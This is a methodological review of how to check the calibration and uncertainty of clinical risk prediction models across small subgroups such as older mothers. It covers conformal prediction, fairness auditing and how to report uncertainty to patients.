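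This is the kind of analysis the reviewers want, and the age bands are narrower than in most studies. However, the top band includes women of both 41 and 46, whose chances of a live birth may differ considerably. If the model were too optimistic for the older women in the band and too pessimistic for the younger ones, the errors could partly cancel out.

The embryo-imaging models were not checked for calibration by age because each age group would have had too few embryos. Calibration was reported only for all ages together, where it was reasonable.

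The Swedish, Chilean and Singaporean models have no such breakdown either, although age was a leading predictor in two of them. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* reports AUCs of 0.65 in Sweden and Chile and 0.60 in Singapore, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for stand-ins for existing risk assessments. Calibration was reasonable in Sweden and Singapore. In Chile the calibration slope was about 1.45 instead of the ideal 1, so the predicted risks were too close to the average. For example, a prediction of 40% would correspond to a real risk of about 50%. Estimates would tend to be too low for groups with above-average predictions, which may include the oldest mothers.

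A shortage of data probably does not explain the missing results in Sweden. If the share of mothers aged 45 and over was similar to the American share, the Swedish records would include roughly 2,200 of them. Even at the average rate, more than 200 would have had one of the adverse outcomes, which is enough for a useful check. The Chilean records would probably include fewer than 20 mothers in this age group. The researchers could not produce a reliable Chilean model for maternal complications alone because there were too few cases.

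One pregnancy study does claim even calibration across age groups. Sah, Mishra and Bafila (2026), in *UttaraRisk-Next*, developed a combination of random forests and gradient boosting for use in Uttarakhand, a mountainous and largely rural Indian state. They used 2,500 synthetic pregnancies, so the results describe artificial records rather than real women, and the paper calls the work a proof of concept. For the outcome of abortion, it reports these results from the 500 records used for validation:

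| Maternal age | Records | AUC | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 45 | 0.521 | 0.018 |
| 20–34 | 312 | 0.571 | 0.021 |
| 35 and over | 143 | 0.553 | 0.023 |

Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by sorting patients into bins of similar predicted risk, measuring the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps. The values in the table are average gaps of about 2 percentage points, which Sah and colleagues interpret as a sign of fairness.

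The youngest group is far too small to support that conclusion. With 45 records and an outcome rate of about a third, the observed frequency has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a gap of 5 or 6 points between predicted and observed frequencies with all the records in one bin, and a larger average gap with several bins. An error of 1.8 points is therefore smaller than expected from a perfectly calibrated model, and the small differences between the three age groups are not meaningful.

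Some of the published numbers also seem inconsistent. The paper gives an abortion rate of 33.8% for the 45 records in the youngest group, but 15 cases would be 33.3% and 16 would be 35.6%. It also gives a mean age of about 34.5 in the validation data, which is hard to reconcile with 71% of the records being under 35 unless nearly all the women were at the top of their age groups.

Good calibration is also easy to achieve when a model barely distinguishes between patients. A model that gave everyone the average risk would be well calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5. The AUCs in the table are not much higher, and at the standard cut-off the model identified fewer than 1% of the abortions. A woman of 18 or 40 would learn little about her own risk from its estimates.

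### Uncertainty of individual estimates

There is very little direct evidence on how individual uncertainty varies with maternal age. None of these studies compares the widths of women's uncertainty intervals between age bands. The pre-eclampsia simulation by Riley and colleagues calculated an interval for every woman, but its main results are averages over all ages.

Hailu (2026), in *Time-series prediction of adverse birth outcomes in the U.S*, used records of 57.9 million American births from 2009 to 2023 to calculate the monthly rate of births with at least one of four problems: preterm birth, low birth weight, a very low score for the baby's condition five minutes after birth, or death soon after birth. Hailu trained a neural network on the first 168 of the 180 monthly rates and used it to forecast the rates for 2023 and later years. Because the network forecast monthly rates rather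 than individual women's risks, poor results for small groups do not show how uncertain predictions for individual women are.

The typical error was 0.18 percentage points for all births. In separate models for subgroups, it was 0.24 points for White mothers, 0.80 for American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, and 1.13 for underweight mothers. The study does not report the typical error by maternal age.

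These differences arise largely because monthly rates fluctuate more in smaller groups. American Indian and Alaska Native mothers had about 2,900 births a month in 2023, and 17.8% of their births had an adverse outcome in 2022. Chance alone would move their monthly rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so even a perfect forecast would have an error nearly as large as the reported one. For White mothers, who had about 222,000 births a month, chance would move the rate by less than 0.1 points. These errors don't measure how uncertain a particular woman's risk is, and Hailu says the forecasts are not intended for individual clinical decisions.

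The model for Uttarakhand gives an interval for each pregnancy, around a synthetic "risk percentage" between 0 and 100. Sah and colleagues build every interval by adding the same two numbers to the prediction, both taken from the model's errors across all the training records. The intervals are therefore equally wide for a woman of 18, 28 or 45, whatever the model has learned about women of that age. Overall, they contained the true value 97.6% of the time, above the 90% target, but coverage could still be much lower in a small age group.

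The closest thing to direct evidence is an older study, *BART with Targeted Smoothing* (Starling, Murray and colleagues, 2018). It modelled the risk of stillbirth at each week from 34 to 42 weeks of pregnancy. BART adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the spread of its posterior draws gives a 95% interval for each woman's risk. The study adapted BART so that a woman's estimated risk changes smoothly from week to week, as obstetricians expect.

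The researchers started with 4,553,868 American pregnancies from 2004 and 2005, of which 7,175 ended in stillbirth. Only 339 of the women were 50 or over. At the average rate of 1.58 stillbirths per 1,000 pregnancies, about 0.5 stillbirths would be expected in a group of that size. The full dataset was too large for the method, so the researchers kept all the stillbirths but only 2% of the live births, and corrected the risks afterwards. Such a sample would include about seven live births to women of 50 or over.

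Starling and colleagues then estimated risks for five hypothetical women. The first is in her early twenties, has no medical problems and is expecting her first baby. The next three are also in their early twenties, but one has high blood pressure, one has high blood pressure and diabetes, and one has a very small baby. The fifth is in her early forties and has diabetes, high blood pressure, other risk factors and an induced labour. The intervals were noticeably wider for women with unusual combinations of characteristics. The researchers attribute this to greater uncertainty about rare and medically complex cases.

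This fits the theory well. In the full dataset, 2.5% of the women were in their forties, 3.5% had diabetes and 1.0% had chronic high blood pressure. If these characteristics were unrelated, only about 39 of the 4.55 million women would have had all three. The real number must be higher, since they tend to occur together, but the fifth woman still belongs to a very small group.

However, the fifth woman differs from the first in her health and labour as well as her age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age. A 42-year-old woman with no medical problems might have a much narrower interval. The study also reports risks as stillbirths per 1,000 births rather than in log-odds, so some of the extra width may come from higher risk rather than from a lack of similar women.

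In IVF, the same effect would tend to hide the uncertainty of older women's estimates. The chance of a live birth falls with age, so estimates for the oldest women are close to zero. A study that reported interval widths only in percentage points could make those estimates look the most certain.

The stillbirth study tested whether its intervals are wide enough. In simulations of three scenarios, with 500 datasets for each, the intervals from the tuned version of the new method contained the true risk 93% to 96% of the time, compared with 74% to 79% for ordinary BART and 72% to 89% for several regressions with smooth curves. On the real data, some of the curve-based models gave much narrower intervals, which the researchers consider implausible because these models ignored interactions between risk factors. But the simulated coverage is an average over all patients, so coverage could be lower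 for those with rare characteristics.

Researchers could answer the question about age with the same anonymised national birth records and public software. They could take the first hypothetical woman, change only her age to 18, 37, 42 and 46, and report the interval at each age in percentage points and log-odds. Repeating this for women with common medical conditions would show whether age adds to the uncertainty that those conditions already cause. So far, the direct evidence includes only one older woman, a hypothetical patient in her early forties with several medical problems.

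## Checking a model group by group before it is used

No record contains a patient's true risk, so nobody can compare a prediction with it. Whether or not a woman delivers preterm, her outcome is compatible with a risk of 3%, 10% or 30%. Researchers therefore have two ways to test whether uncertainty intervals are right. In a simulation, they choose the true risks and count how often the intervals contain them, as Starling and colleagues did for stillbirth. With real patients, they can only compare predictions with the outcomes of groups.

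Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no statistical method avoids this problem. Suppose a method produces intervals guaranteed to contain the true risk 95% of the time, whatever the relationship between characteristics and outcome. If no two patients have exactly the same characteristics, nobody can tell from the data whether everyone has a 10% risk, or a tenth of patients are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to. The intervals must allow for both possibilities, so they often have to reach 0% or 100%. If everyone's risk were 10%, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 75 percentage points, even with unlimited data.

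Narrower intervals require either assumptions, such as a smooth curve for age, or groups of patients who share a recorded value. An age band is one such group, and researchers can count how many patients in it have the outcome.

### Comparing observed with expected events

A sensible order is to count the patients and events in each age band, compare observed with expected events, draw calibration curves, examine the interval widths, and then repeat the checks with patients from elsewhere.

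Researchers can count the patients in each group before fitting a model, as Riley and colleagues showed with the ethnic groups in the kidney injury example. The number of patients who have the outcome matters even more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule of thumb that validation studies, which test a model on new patients, should include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve.

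Suppose researchers validate a model on a second invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, with the same ages and risks as the first. Only the 20–34 and 35–39 age bands would have at least 100 complications, and only the 20–34 band would have at least 200.

Even these numbers can be too low. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated validation studies of a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the c-statistic was 0.09 wide on average, but the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. With 200 events, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide. A study can therefore have enough events to measure discrimination precisely but too few to measure calibration precisely.

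The simplest calibration check divides the observed number of events (O) by the number the model predicts (E). The ratio should be close to 1. If the model is right and a band has a risk of p, then approximately:

standard error of ln(O/E) = √[(1−p)/E]

For women of 45 and over, this is √(0.85/4.5), or 0.43, which gives a 95% range of about 0.43 to 2.3. The table shows the ranges for all five bands and the results for the straight-line model from the first cohort, which gives women of 46 a risk of 8.4% instead of 15%. All figures are illustrative and assume that each band has its expected number of complications.

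| Maternal age | Complications | O/E for a correct model (95% range) | O/E for the straight-line model (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 32 | 1.00 (0.72–1.39) | 1.53 (1.09–2.13) |
| 20–34 | 456 | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) | 0.96 (0.88–1.05) |
| 35–39 | 112 | 1.00 (0.84–1.20) | 0.97 (0.81–1.16) |
| 40–44 | 37 | 1.00 (0.74–1.36) | 1.27 (0.93–1.72) |
| 45 and over | 4.5 | 1.00 (0.43–2.3) | 1.78 (0.76–4.2) |

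The straight-line model predicts exactly the right total number of complications across all ages. The clearest evidence of a poor fit in any age band comes from women under 20, as it did in the earlier chi-squared test. The interval for women aged 45 and over includes 1.

The check can easily miss a true risk that is half or double the prediction. If the model correctly predicts a 15% risk for the 30 oldest women, between one and eight of them will usually have the complication, so researchers might treat any other number as a warning. With this rule, they would notice a true risk of 30% in about 57% of studies and a true risk of 7.5% in about 10%.

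Narrowing the range to 0.8–1.25 would take about 66 complications, which means 437 women aged 45 and over. A cohort with the same age distribution would need about 146,000 pregnancies to include that many. Almost no hospital could collect that many pregnancies, but a national register could, because the United States has about that many births every two weeks.

Treatment can also distort the ratio. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out that a model can seem to overestimate risk in a group whose members receive effective treatment. For example, if doctors give preventive treatment to more women over 40, these women may have fewer complications than a model predicts for untreated women. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without treatment, which requires good data on why doctors treated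 some patients and not others.

### Calibration curves, interval widths and outside data

The O/E ratio gives one number per band, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A calibration curve shows how often the outcome occurred at each level of predicted risk, and a confidence band around the curve shows how precisely the study measured that frequency.

Riley and colleagues illustrate how much these curves vary by chance. They took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed its predicted risks were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%.

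A calibration curve describes patients who have the same predicted risk, whatever their other characteristics. Riley and colleagues show one for a model of breast cancer recurrence in their paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, so the model probably underestimated their risk. But the curve does not show whether the model was equally wrong for older and younger patients. Separate curves by age, sex or ethnicity would help to show this, although their confidence bands will be wide unless the dataset is very large.

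The width of a patient's interval depends on the development data, so researchers cannot calculate it from validation data alone. Developers need to supply the covariances of the weights, the bootstrap models or the original data so that researchers can calculate an interval for every patient and compare the widths between groups. Riley and colleagues cite a study by Fanconi and colleagues that did this for cancer patients starting chemotherapy and found that predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Researchers should check calibration before they compare widths, because a narrow interval around a wrong risk would otherwise look reassuring.

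The last step is to repeat the checks in another hospital or country. They can detect a large error even in a small group. A model that applied the Swedish preterm birth rate of 8.4% to women aged 45 and over would predict 12 preterm births among the 143 women of that age at the Turkish referral hospital. There were about 30, so O/E would be 2.5, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.4.

### Conformal prediction

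Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, or a range for a measurement such as birth weight. The sets are guaranteed to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model has the wrong form. This guarantee applies to outcomes, not to risks.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model and sets aside n other patients with known outcomes, called the calibration set.
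2. Each of these patients gets a score for how badly the prediction fitted the outcome. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The score at position 0.9 × (n+1), rounded up, becomes the threshold.
4. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

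If the new patient comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

That 90% is an average over all patients, so a group that makes up 0.3% of them can have zero coverage and barely change the total. At a target of 90%, any group with less than a tenth of the patients could have zero coverage without breaking the guarantee.

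This can happen with a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a developer uses the 10,000 pregnancies of the second invented cohort as the calibration set for the model with one term per age band, and assume that the model has the right risks. The score for "no complication" is then simply the predicted risk, and the threshold comes out at 0.10. All women under 45 get a set containing only "no complication". For women of 45 and over, "no complication" scores 0.15 and "complication" scores 0.85. Both are above the threshold, so their set is empty, and an empty set is always wrong. Overall coverage is 93%, but it is zero for the oldest women. (Developers often replace an empty set with the likeliest outcome, which would raise coverage in this band to 85%.)

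The sets are also useless for finding complications, because they miss all of the roughly 640 cases. When an outcome has a risk of 6%, always answering "no event" gives 94% coverage. Barber argues that when outcomes are this unpredictable, it is better to estimate the risk, and coverage of the outcome is not a meaningful target.

### Coverage for each group and each outcome

One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration patients. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. It guarantees average coverage of at least 90% within every group if new patients resemble the calibration patients in the same group.

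In the invented cohort, women under 40 would still get the prediction "no complication", while women of 40 and over would get a set containing both outcomes, which always includes the true outcome but gives no information about which one will occur.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each outcome, so that the sets include the true outcome for at least 90% of women with a complication and at least 90% of women without one. The method then no longer misses the complications. However, the 9,200 women aged 20–39 would get a set containing both outcomes, and the other 800 would get a set containing only "complication", even though at least 85% of them will not have one. A clinician who read that set as a prediction would be misled.

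Separate thresholds are unreliable for small groups. The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the achieved coverage follows a beta distribution, which is wide when the calibration set is small. With 30 calibration patients and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage is about 5 percentage points, and coverage falls below 85% about one time in seven. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. These figures assume that no two patients have the same score.

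A group also needs at least 9 calibration patients for a target of 90% and 19 for a target of 95%. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the last score, and the standard method includes every possible outcome. Separate thresholds for each combination of age group and outcome would fail for women of 45 and over in the invented cohort, because only four or five of them have the complication.

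Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found these problems when predicting future brain scan and cognitive measurements for people in two studies of Alzheimer's disease. Standard methods achieved the intended coverage overall but fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. These 57 cases seem to include failures of both the single threshold and the separate thresholds.

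The two methods failed for different reasons. A single threshold gave ranges that were too narrow for groups with unusually large prediction errors, and more data would not fix that. Separate thresholds failed when a group had too few calibration patients. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, coverage was only 58%, against a target of 95%. The standard method gives infinitely wide ranges to very small groups. Zhong and colleagues had replaced these with finite ranges, which made them usable but removed the coverage guarantee.

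For people aged 80 and over, the single threshold gave about 85% coverage in both studies, against a target of 90%. These figures come from only 103 and 145 visits, so chance could explain either result alone, but the agreement between the studies makes a real shortfall more likely. Pooling calibration data and preventing the ranges from becoming too narrow restored coverage for nearly all the high-risk groups, but made some ranges about twice as wide.

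Other studies have found a similar trade-off. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicted changes in brain volume and found that a single threshold missed its target in most patient groups, while a separate threshold for each group met it. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) used hospital records and found that methods designed to protect small groups often gave larger prediction sets and less stable results.

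### Comparing demographic groups in skin-lesion diagnosis

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) proposed using conformal prediction to measure fairness. They used a Google model that converts skin images into lists of numbers, and trained a small neural network to diagnose lesions from those numbers. One dataset had 23,254 images, mostly from white patients, with eight possible diagnoses, and the other had 12,209 images from Asian patients, with twelve.

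The researchers set one threshold per dataset, with a coverage target of 80%. They measured uncertainty by the number of diagnoses in a patient's set. In the first dataset, most sets contained one or two diagnoses. They divided these patients into three age groups (under 30, 30–60 and over 60) and calculated how often the true diagnosis was among the two most probable ones in the set. For each type of lesion, this figure was between 80% and 100% in all three age groups. In the Asian dataset, it was about 70% to 90%.

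Bhattacharyya and colleagues present these results as evidence of robust and fair performance, but they don't report coverage for each age group or sex. Observed coverage matched the target in each dataset as a whole, which the method largely guarantees. An 80% target could be met even if a group with a fifth of the patients had no coverage at all. The accuracy figures make such an extreme failure unlikely, but a range of 80% to 100% still allows substantial differences between age groups. Some lesions were also rare. The first dataset had only 239 images of dermatofibroma, about 48 of them in the test set, so dividing those 48 by age leaves very few per group.

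The comparison between white and Asian patients is even harder to interpret. Choosing among twelve diagnoses is harder than choosing among eight, and the images came from different sources. The Asian dataset also has no information on age or sex. Larger prediction sets for one group could mean that the model had learned less about that group, or that the group's lesions are harder to tell apart. Reporting coverage and average set size for each group, with intervals, would test fairness more directly.

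### How small test groups distort the results

Even if a model works equally well for every group, small groups can get worse calibration scores. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* with simulated, perfectly calibrated predictions. Standard measures of calibration error, including the one reported for the Uttarakhand model, gave higher values in smaller samples because they count chance differences as errors. They propose a measure that corrects for most of this bias.

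Petersen and colleagues also tested two models on real data. The first predicted reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia. Although they examined only groups with at least 100 people in the test data, the intervals were so wide that they could hardly say whether the model was fair. They tested the second, which predicted depression, on about 160,000 people, with at least 2,000 in each group, and found clear differences between groups, with AUCs from 0.6 to 0.75. They conclude that including enough people from each group in the test data is at least as important as including them in the training data. They recommend reporting an interval for each group separately, so that experts in the field can judge which differences matter.

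When a group is small, some measures can take only a few values or cannot be calculated at all. If five women in an age band have a complication, the model's sensitivity can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If none do, sensitivity is undefined. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for 21 measures.

*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. In the validation data, its accuracy was 100% for patients aged 40 and over, but there were only four of them, so the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. Among 22 patients under 16, two did not respond to the drug. The model ranked those two above everyone else in the group, giving an AUC of 1.00, but it flagged neither of them, so its sensitivity was zero.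 The paper sensibly draws no conclusion about fairness.

Merging small groups gives narrower intervals but can hide the differences researchers are looking for. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson checked a covid-19 risk model using three categories: white, Black, and all other races. They found the third of little use because it combined, for example, Asian and American Indian patients. Their later paper, *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), introduces a method that estimates error rates for much smaller groups using the overall error rate and the records of other patients, including those with no recorded outcome.

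This is another form of borrowing strength, and it also depends on an assumption, namely that a patient's group gives no extra information about the outcome once the other recorded characteristics are known. That assumption is questionable in a fairness check, because an unrecorded difference between groups may be what makes the model wrong. The method still worked in simulations where the assumption was false, but simulations cannot cover every way the assumption could fail.

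### Choosing the age bands

The choice of age bands can change the result of a check. In the second invented cohort, the straight-line model gives these illustrative results for older women:

| Oldest band | Women | O/E for the straight-line model | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 and over | 2,000 | 1.04 | 0.89–1.21 |
| 40 and over | 400 | 1.31 | 0.98–1.75 |
| 45 and over | 30 | 1.78 | 0.76–4.2 |

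With a cut-point of 35, the model looks well calibrated for older women, because 80% of them are under 40. A cut-point of 45 isolates the women with the largest error but leaves too few to measure it. The band of 40 and over comes closest to revealing the problem. Researchers who choose the bands after seeing these results could, even unintentionally, make the model look better or worse than it is.

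Anyone checking a model should choose the age bands in advance, preferably with boundaries at ages where care or risk is known to change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that no model can realistically be calibrated for every combination of characteristics, and suggests calibration plots for groups specified beforehand. Using both broad and narrow bands would show how much the conclusion depends on the cut-points.

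Bands chosen in advance can still miss an unexpected problem. Neher and Wolfson developed an "unfairness tree", which searches for the characteristics and cut-points that best separate patients whose predicted risks are too high from those whose predicted risks are too low. They applied it to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, in data from 30,510 patients. The models had similar overall AUCs, of about 0.78 to 0.82, but age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly separated patients for whom the models performed differently. Most of the groups the tree found combined three or more characteristics.

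A search like this will find some differences by chance. The tree corrects for the number of characteristics it tests. In simulations with a perfectly calibrated model and 1,000 patients, it wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time. But a difference tends to look larger than it is in the data used to find it, so Neher and Wolfson treat their estimates as exploratory and re-examined the groups in separate test data. Their results were more stable when they excluded groups of fewer than 50 patients. In the invented cohort, that rule would exclude the 30 women aged 45 and over unless the search combined them with younger women.

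### Overlapping groups and multiple comparisons

A model may fail only for women with a particular combination of characteristics. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly the number of combinations grows. Three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2,592 groups. In the invented cohort, dividing each age band by six ethnic groups and by first or later child would give 60 groups. The 30 oldest women would be spread over 12 of them, an average of 2.5 women each.

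Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% with five separate bands and 95% with 60 separate groups. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five bands, this widens the range of O/E for women of 45 and over from 0.43–2.3 to about 0.33–3.1. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real errors in small groups even harder to find.

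Less strict methods are available. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether each group's error exceeds a chosen tolerance and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives confidence bounds that hold for many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) uses a single test of whether the model is poorly calibrated for any group, which needs less data than identifying which group is affected. None of these methods can produce precise estimates from data on 30 women.

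Some proposals relax the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise one that multiplies a group's shortfall in performance by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population, such as women of 45 and over (0.3%), would always pass, however badly the model worked for it. The rule also discourages data collection, because adding members of a small group to the data makes the test harder to pass.

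Himmelreich and colleagues suggest applying the same standard to every group and deciding explicitly who has the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a model is acceptable until the data show that it fails for some group, while their "pessimist" presumes that it is unacceptable until the data show that it works for every group.

Suppose the standard for the invented cohort is an O/E between 0.8 and 1.25. The optimist would accept the correct model because none of its ranges lies entirely outside those limits. The pessimist would require every range to lie entirely inside them, and only the ranges for women aged 20–34 and 35–39 do. For the other 800 women, the right conclusion is "not shown", which does not mean "no difference". The straight-line model's result for women aged 45 and over is also "not shown", although the model predicts little more than half their true risk.

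## Reporting uncertainty to clinicians, patients and regulators

A hospital choosing a model usually sees only what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes only one AUC and one calibration curve for all patients, the hospital cannot tell whether anyone has shown that the model works for women aged 45 and over, or how uncertain the risk estimates for these women are.

### What to report for each subgroup

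A report needs only about ten numbers per subgroup to answer these questions. This blank table sets them out for maternal age bands:

| | Under 20 | 20–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the development data | | | | | |
| Events in the development data | | | | | |
| Women in the validation data | | | | | |
| Events in the validation data | | | | | |
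| Mean interval width (percentage points) | | | | | |
| Narrowest and widest interval | | | | | |
| Median effective sample size | | | | | |
| Observed/expected events, with 95% interval | | | | | |
| Share of women whose interval crosses the risk threshold | | | | | |
| Settings where researchers have tested the model | | | | | |

The counts from the development data help explain the interval widths, and the counts from the validation data show how well anyone could check the model.

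The mean interval width for a group can hide how much widths vary within it. In the kidney injury example, the expected intervals averaged 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. But Riley and colleagues also report that the widths ranged from 0.2 to 71 points among White patients and from 3 to 66 among Asian patients, so some White patients would also have extremely uncertain estimates.

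The share of intervals that cross the threshold shows how often the uncertainty could affect a decision. Suppose a clinic acts at a risk of 10% and uses the model with one term per age band. In the invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, the intervals of 800 women (8%) cross that threshold. These are all the women under 20 or over 39.

But this share does not reliably show how wide the intervals are. If the threshold were 6%, the intervals of all 9,600 women under 40 would cross it. The interval for women of 45 and over is by far the widest, but it would not cross the threshold because it starts at 6.1%. A report should therefore state the threshold and give both the share and the width.

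If nobody has tested the model in a group, the last row should say "none", because merging the group with a larger one would hide the gap. Visible gaps, such as empty cells in a standard table, could make a source more credible, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a paper on how information about medicines reaches doctors and patients.

### The prediction instability plot

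A prediction instability plot shows how each patient's predicted risk varies when the model is refitted to bootstrap samples. The horizontal axis shows the original model's prediction, and the vertical axis shows the refitted models' predictions, so each patient appears as a vertical strip of points. If the model is stable, the strips are short and lie close to the diagonal.

Riley and colleagues drew a simplified version for five heart attack patients, using two models of death within 30 days. They developed one model from 40,830 patients (2,851 deaths) and the other from a random 500 of those patients (35 deaths). Both used the same method and eight candidate predictors. After 10,000 refits, the smaller dataset gave far longer strips. One patient had a risk of 24% with an interval of about 8% to 58%, which corresponds to an effective sample size of only about 11 patients.

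The banded model for the invented cohort would have just five strips, because all the women in a band share one risk. The strip for women aged 20–34 would run from about 5.5% to 6.5%, and the one for women of 45 and over from roughly 3% to 27%. A model with more predictors would have thousands of strips, and the strips for the 30 oldest women would be hard to see among the rest. Drawing a separate panel for each age band, with the same axes, would keep them visible.

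The plot has the same limitations as the bootstrap, so the strip for an age band without any stillbirths would have no height. The straight-line model's strip at age 46 would also be reassuringly short, but in the wrong place. Readers therefore need the calibration results alongside the plot.

A related graph, the classification instability plot, shows how often the refitted models put a patient on the other side of the risk threshold.

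### Should patients see the interval?

Even tools for the same condition differ in whether they show uncertainty. CRASH shows an interval with its predictions for patients with a brain injury, while a similar tool called IMPACT does not.

Riley and colleagues give five reasons for presenting uncertainty:

1. It gives a more complete picture than a single number. Medical journals already expect trials to report treatment effects with confidence intervals.
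2. It shows health professionals and policymakers how strong the evidence behind a model is, and where more research would help.
3. It helps reviewers, regulators and guideline bodies to appraise the model.
4. It can reveal that the model is unreliable for some groups, which a single risk estimate hides.
5. It lets doctors answer patients who ask how sure they are about a risk.

Only the last reason depends on telling patients about the intervals. Someone could accept the other four and still think that intervals should be in the technical report but not in the consultation.

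The researchers also consulted patients and members of the public. Groups involved in STANDING Together, an initiative to make health datasets more diverse and inclusive, generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. A group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, thought doctors should include intervals when explaining treatment choices. One member remembered a consultant giving a patient a "70% chance of survival", and thought knowing the interval might have led to different treatment. The same member called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the information, especially if only one treatment was available. People who join such groups may be more interested in evidence than most patients, so their views may not represent those of a typical patient.

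Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing uncertainty to every patient by default. One reason is that a single risk is already hard to explain, because it does not tell patients what will happen to them, and an interval adds epistemic uncertainty. They cite Kattan and Gerds, who have argued against presenting this added uncertainty, and accept that presenting it may often complicate the conversation unnecessarily.

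Another objection is that reporting uncertainty may worry patients or reduce their trust in doctors. Riley and colleagues quote guidance from the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which warns that uncertainty around a risk may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". They also cite a review in which Politi and colleagues concluded that people's reactions may depend on their personality and values, and on how the doctor presents the uncertainty.

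The same interval can also matter to one patient and not to another. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might find even the upper end acceptable, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests.

These are good arguments against giving every patient an interval. They are weaker where certainty differs between groups, because a single number then looks equally reliable for a woman of 28 and a woman of 46. A doctor could mention uncertainty only when it is unusually large, but would need to see the intervals to know when to do so.

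### How people react to uncertain risks

The evidence that intervals cause worry comes largely from hypothetical scenarios. Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, ran two online experiments in which adults aged 40 and over imagined receiving a personal risk of bowel cancer. In the first, 240 participants saw either a single figure or a range. The range increased worry, particularly among less optimistic people and when it appeared as text instead of a picture. In the second, with 135 participants, more elaborate text and pictures produced similar reactions.

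The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes the first result a little differently, reporting that the range increased worry and perceived risk in text but reduced both in a bar graph. It also describes earlier focus groups with 48 American adults, most of whom found a range of 5% to 13% more worrying than a single figure of 9%, though some had the opposite reaction or didn't mind either way. More worry is not always harmful, because someone who sees only the 9% may worry too little if the risk really could be 13%.

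Changing how a range looks seems to make little difference. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) showed 1,300 UK adults a fictional genetic report for a woman with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene. The report said, for example, that about 2 to 5 out of 8 such women develop ovarian cancer without treatment. Participants saw either the text alone or the text with a row of eight icons, which marked the range with grey shading, a gradient or arrows.

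The researchers found no overall effect of format on whether people understood the main messages. Participants with icons did slightly better than those with text alone on the message about breast cancer, but format explained only 0.3% of the variation in scores. Icons helped somewhat more with remembering the numbers. Every participant received a range, so designers can use the trial to decide how to present one, but not to judge whether patients would be better off without it.

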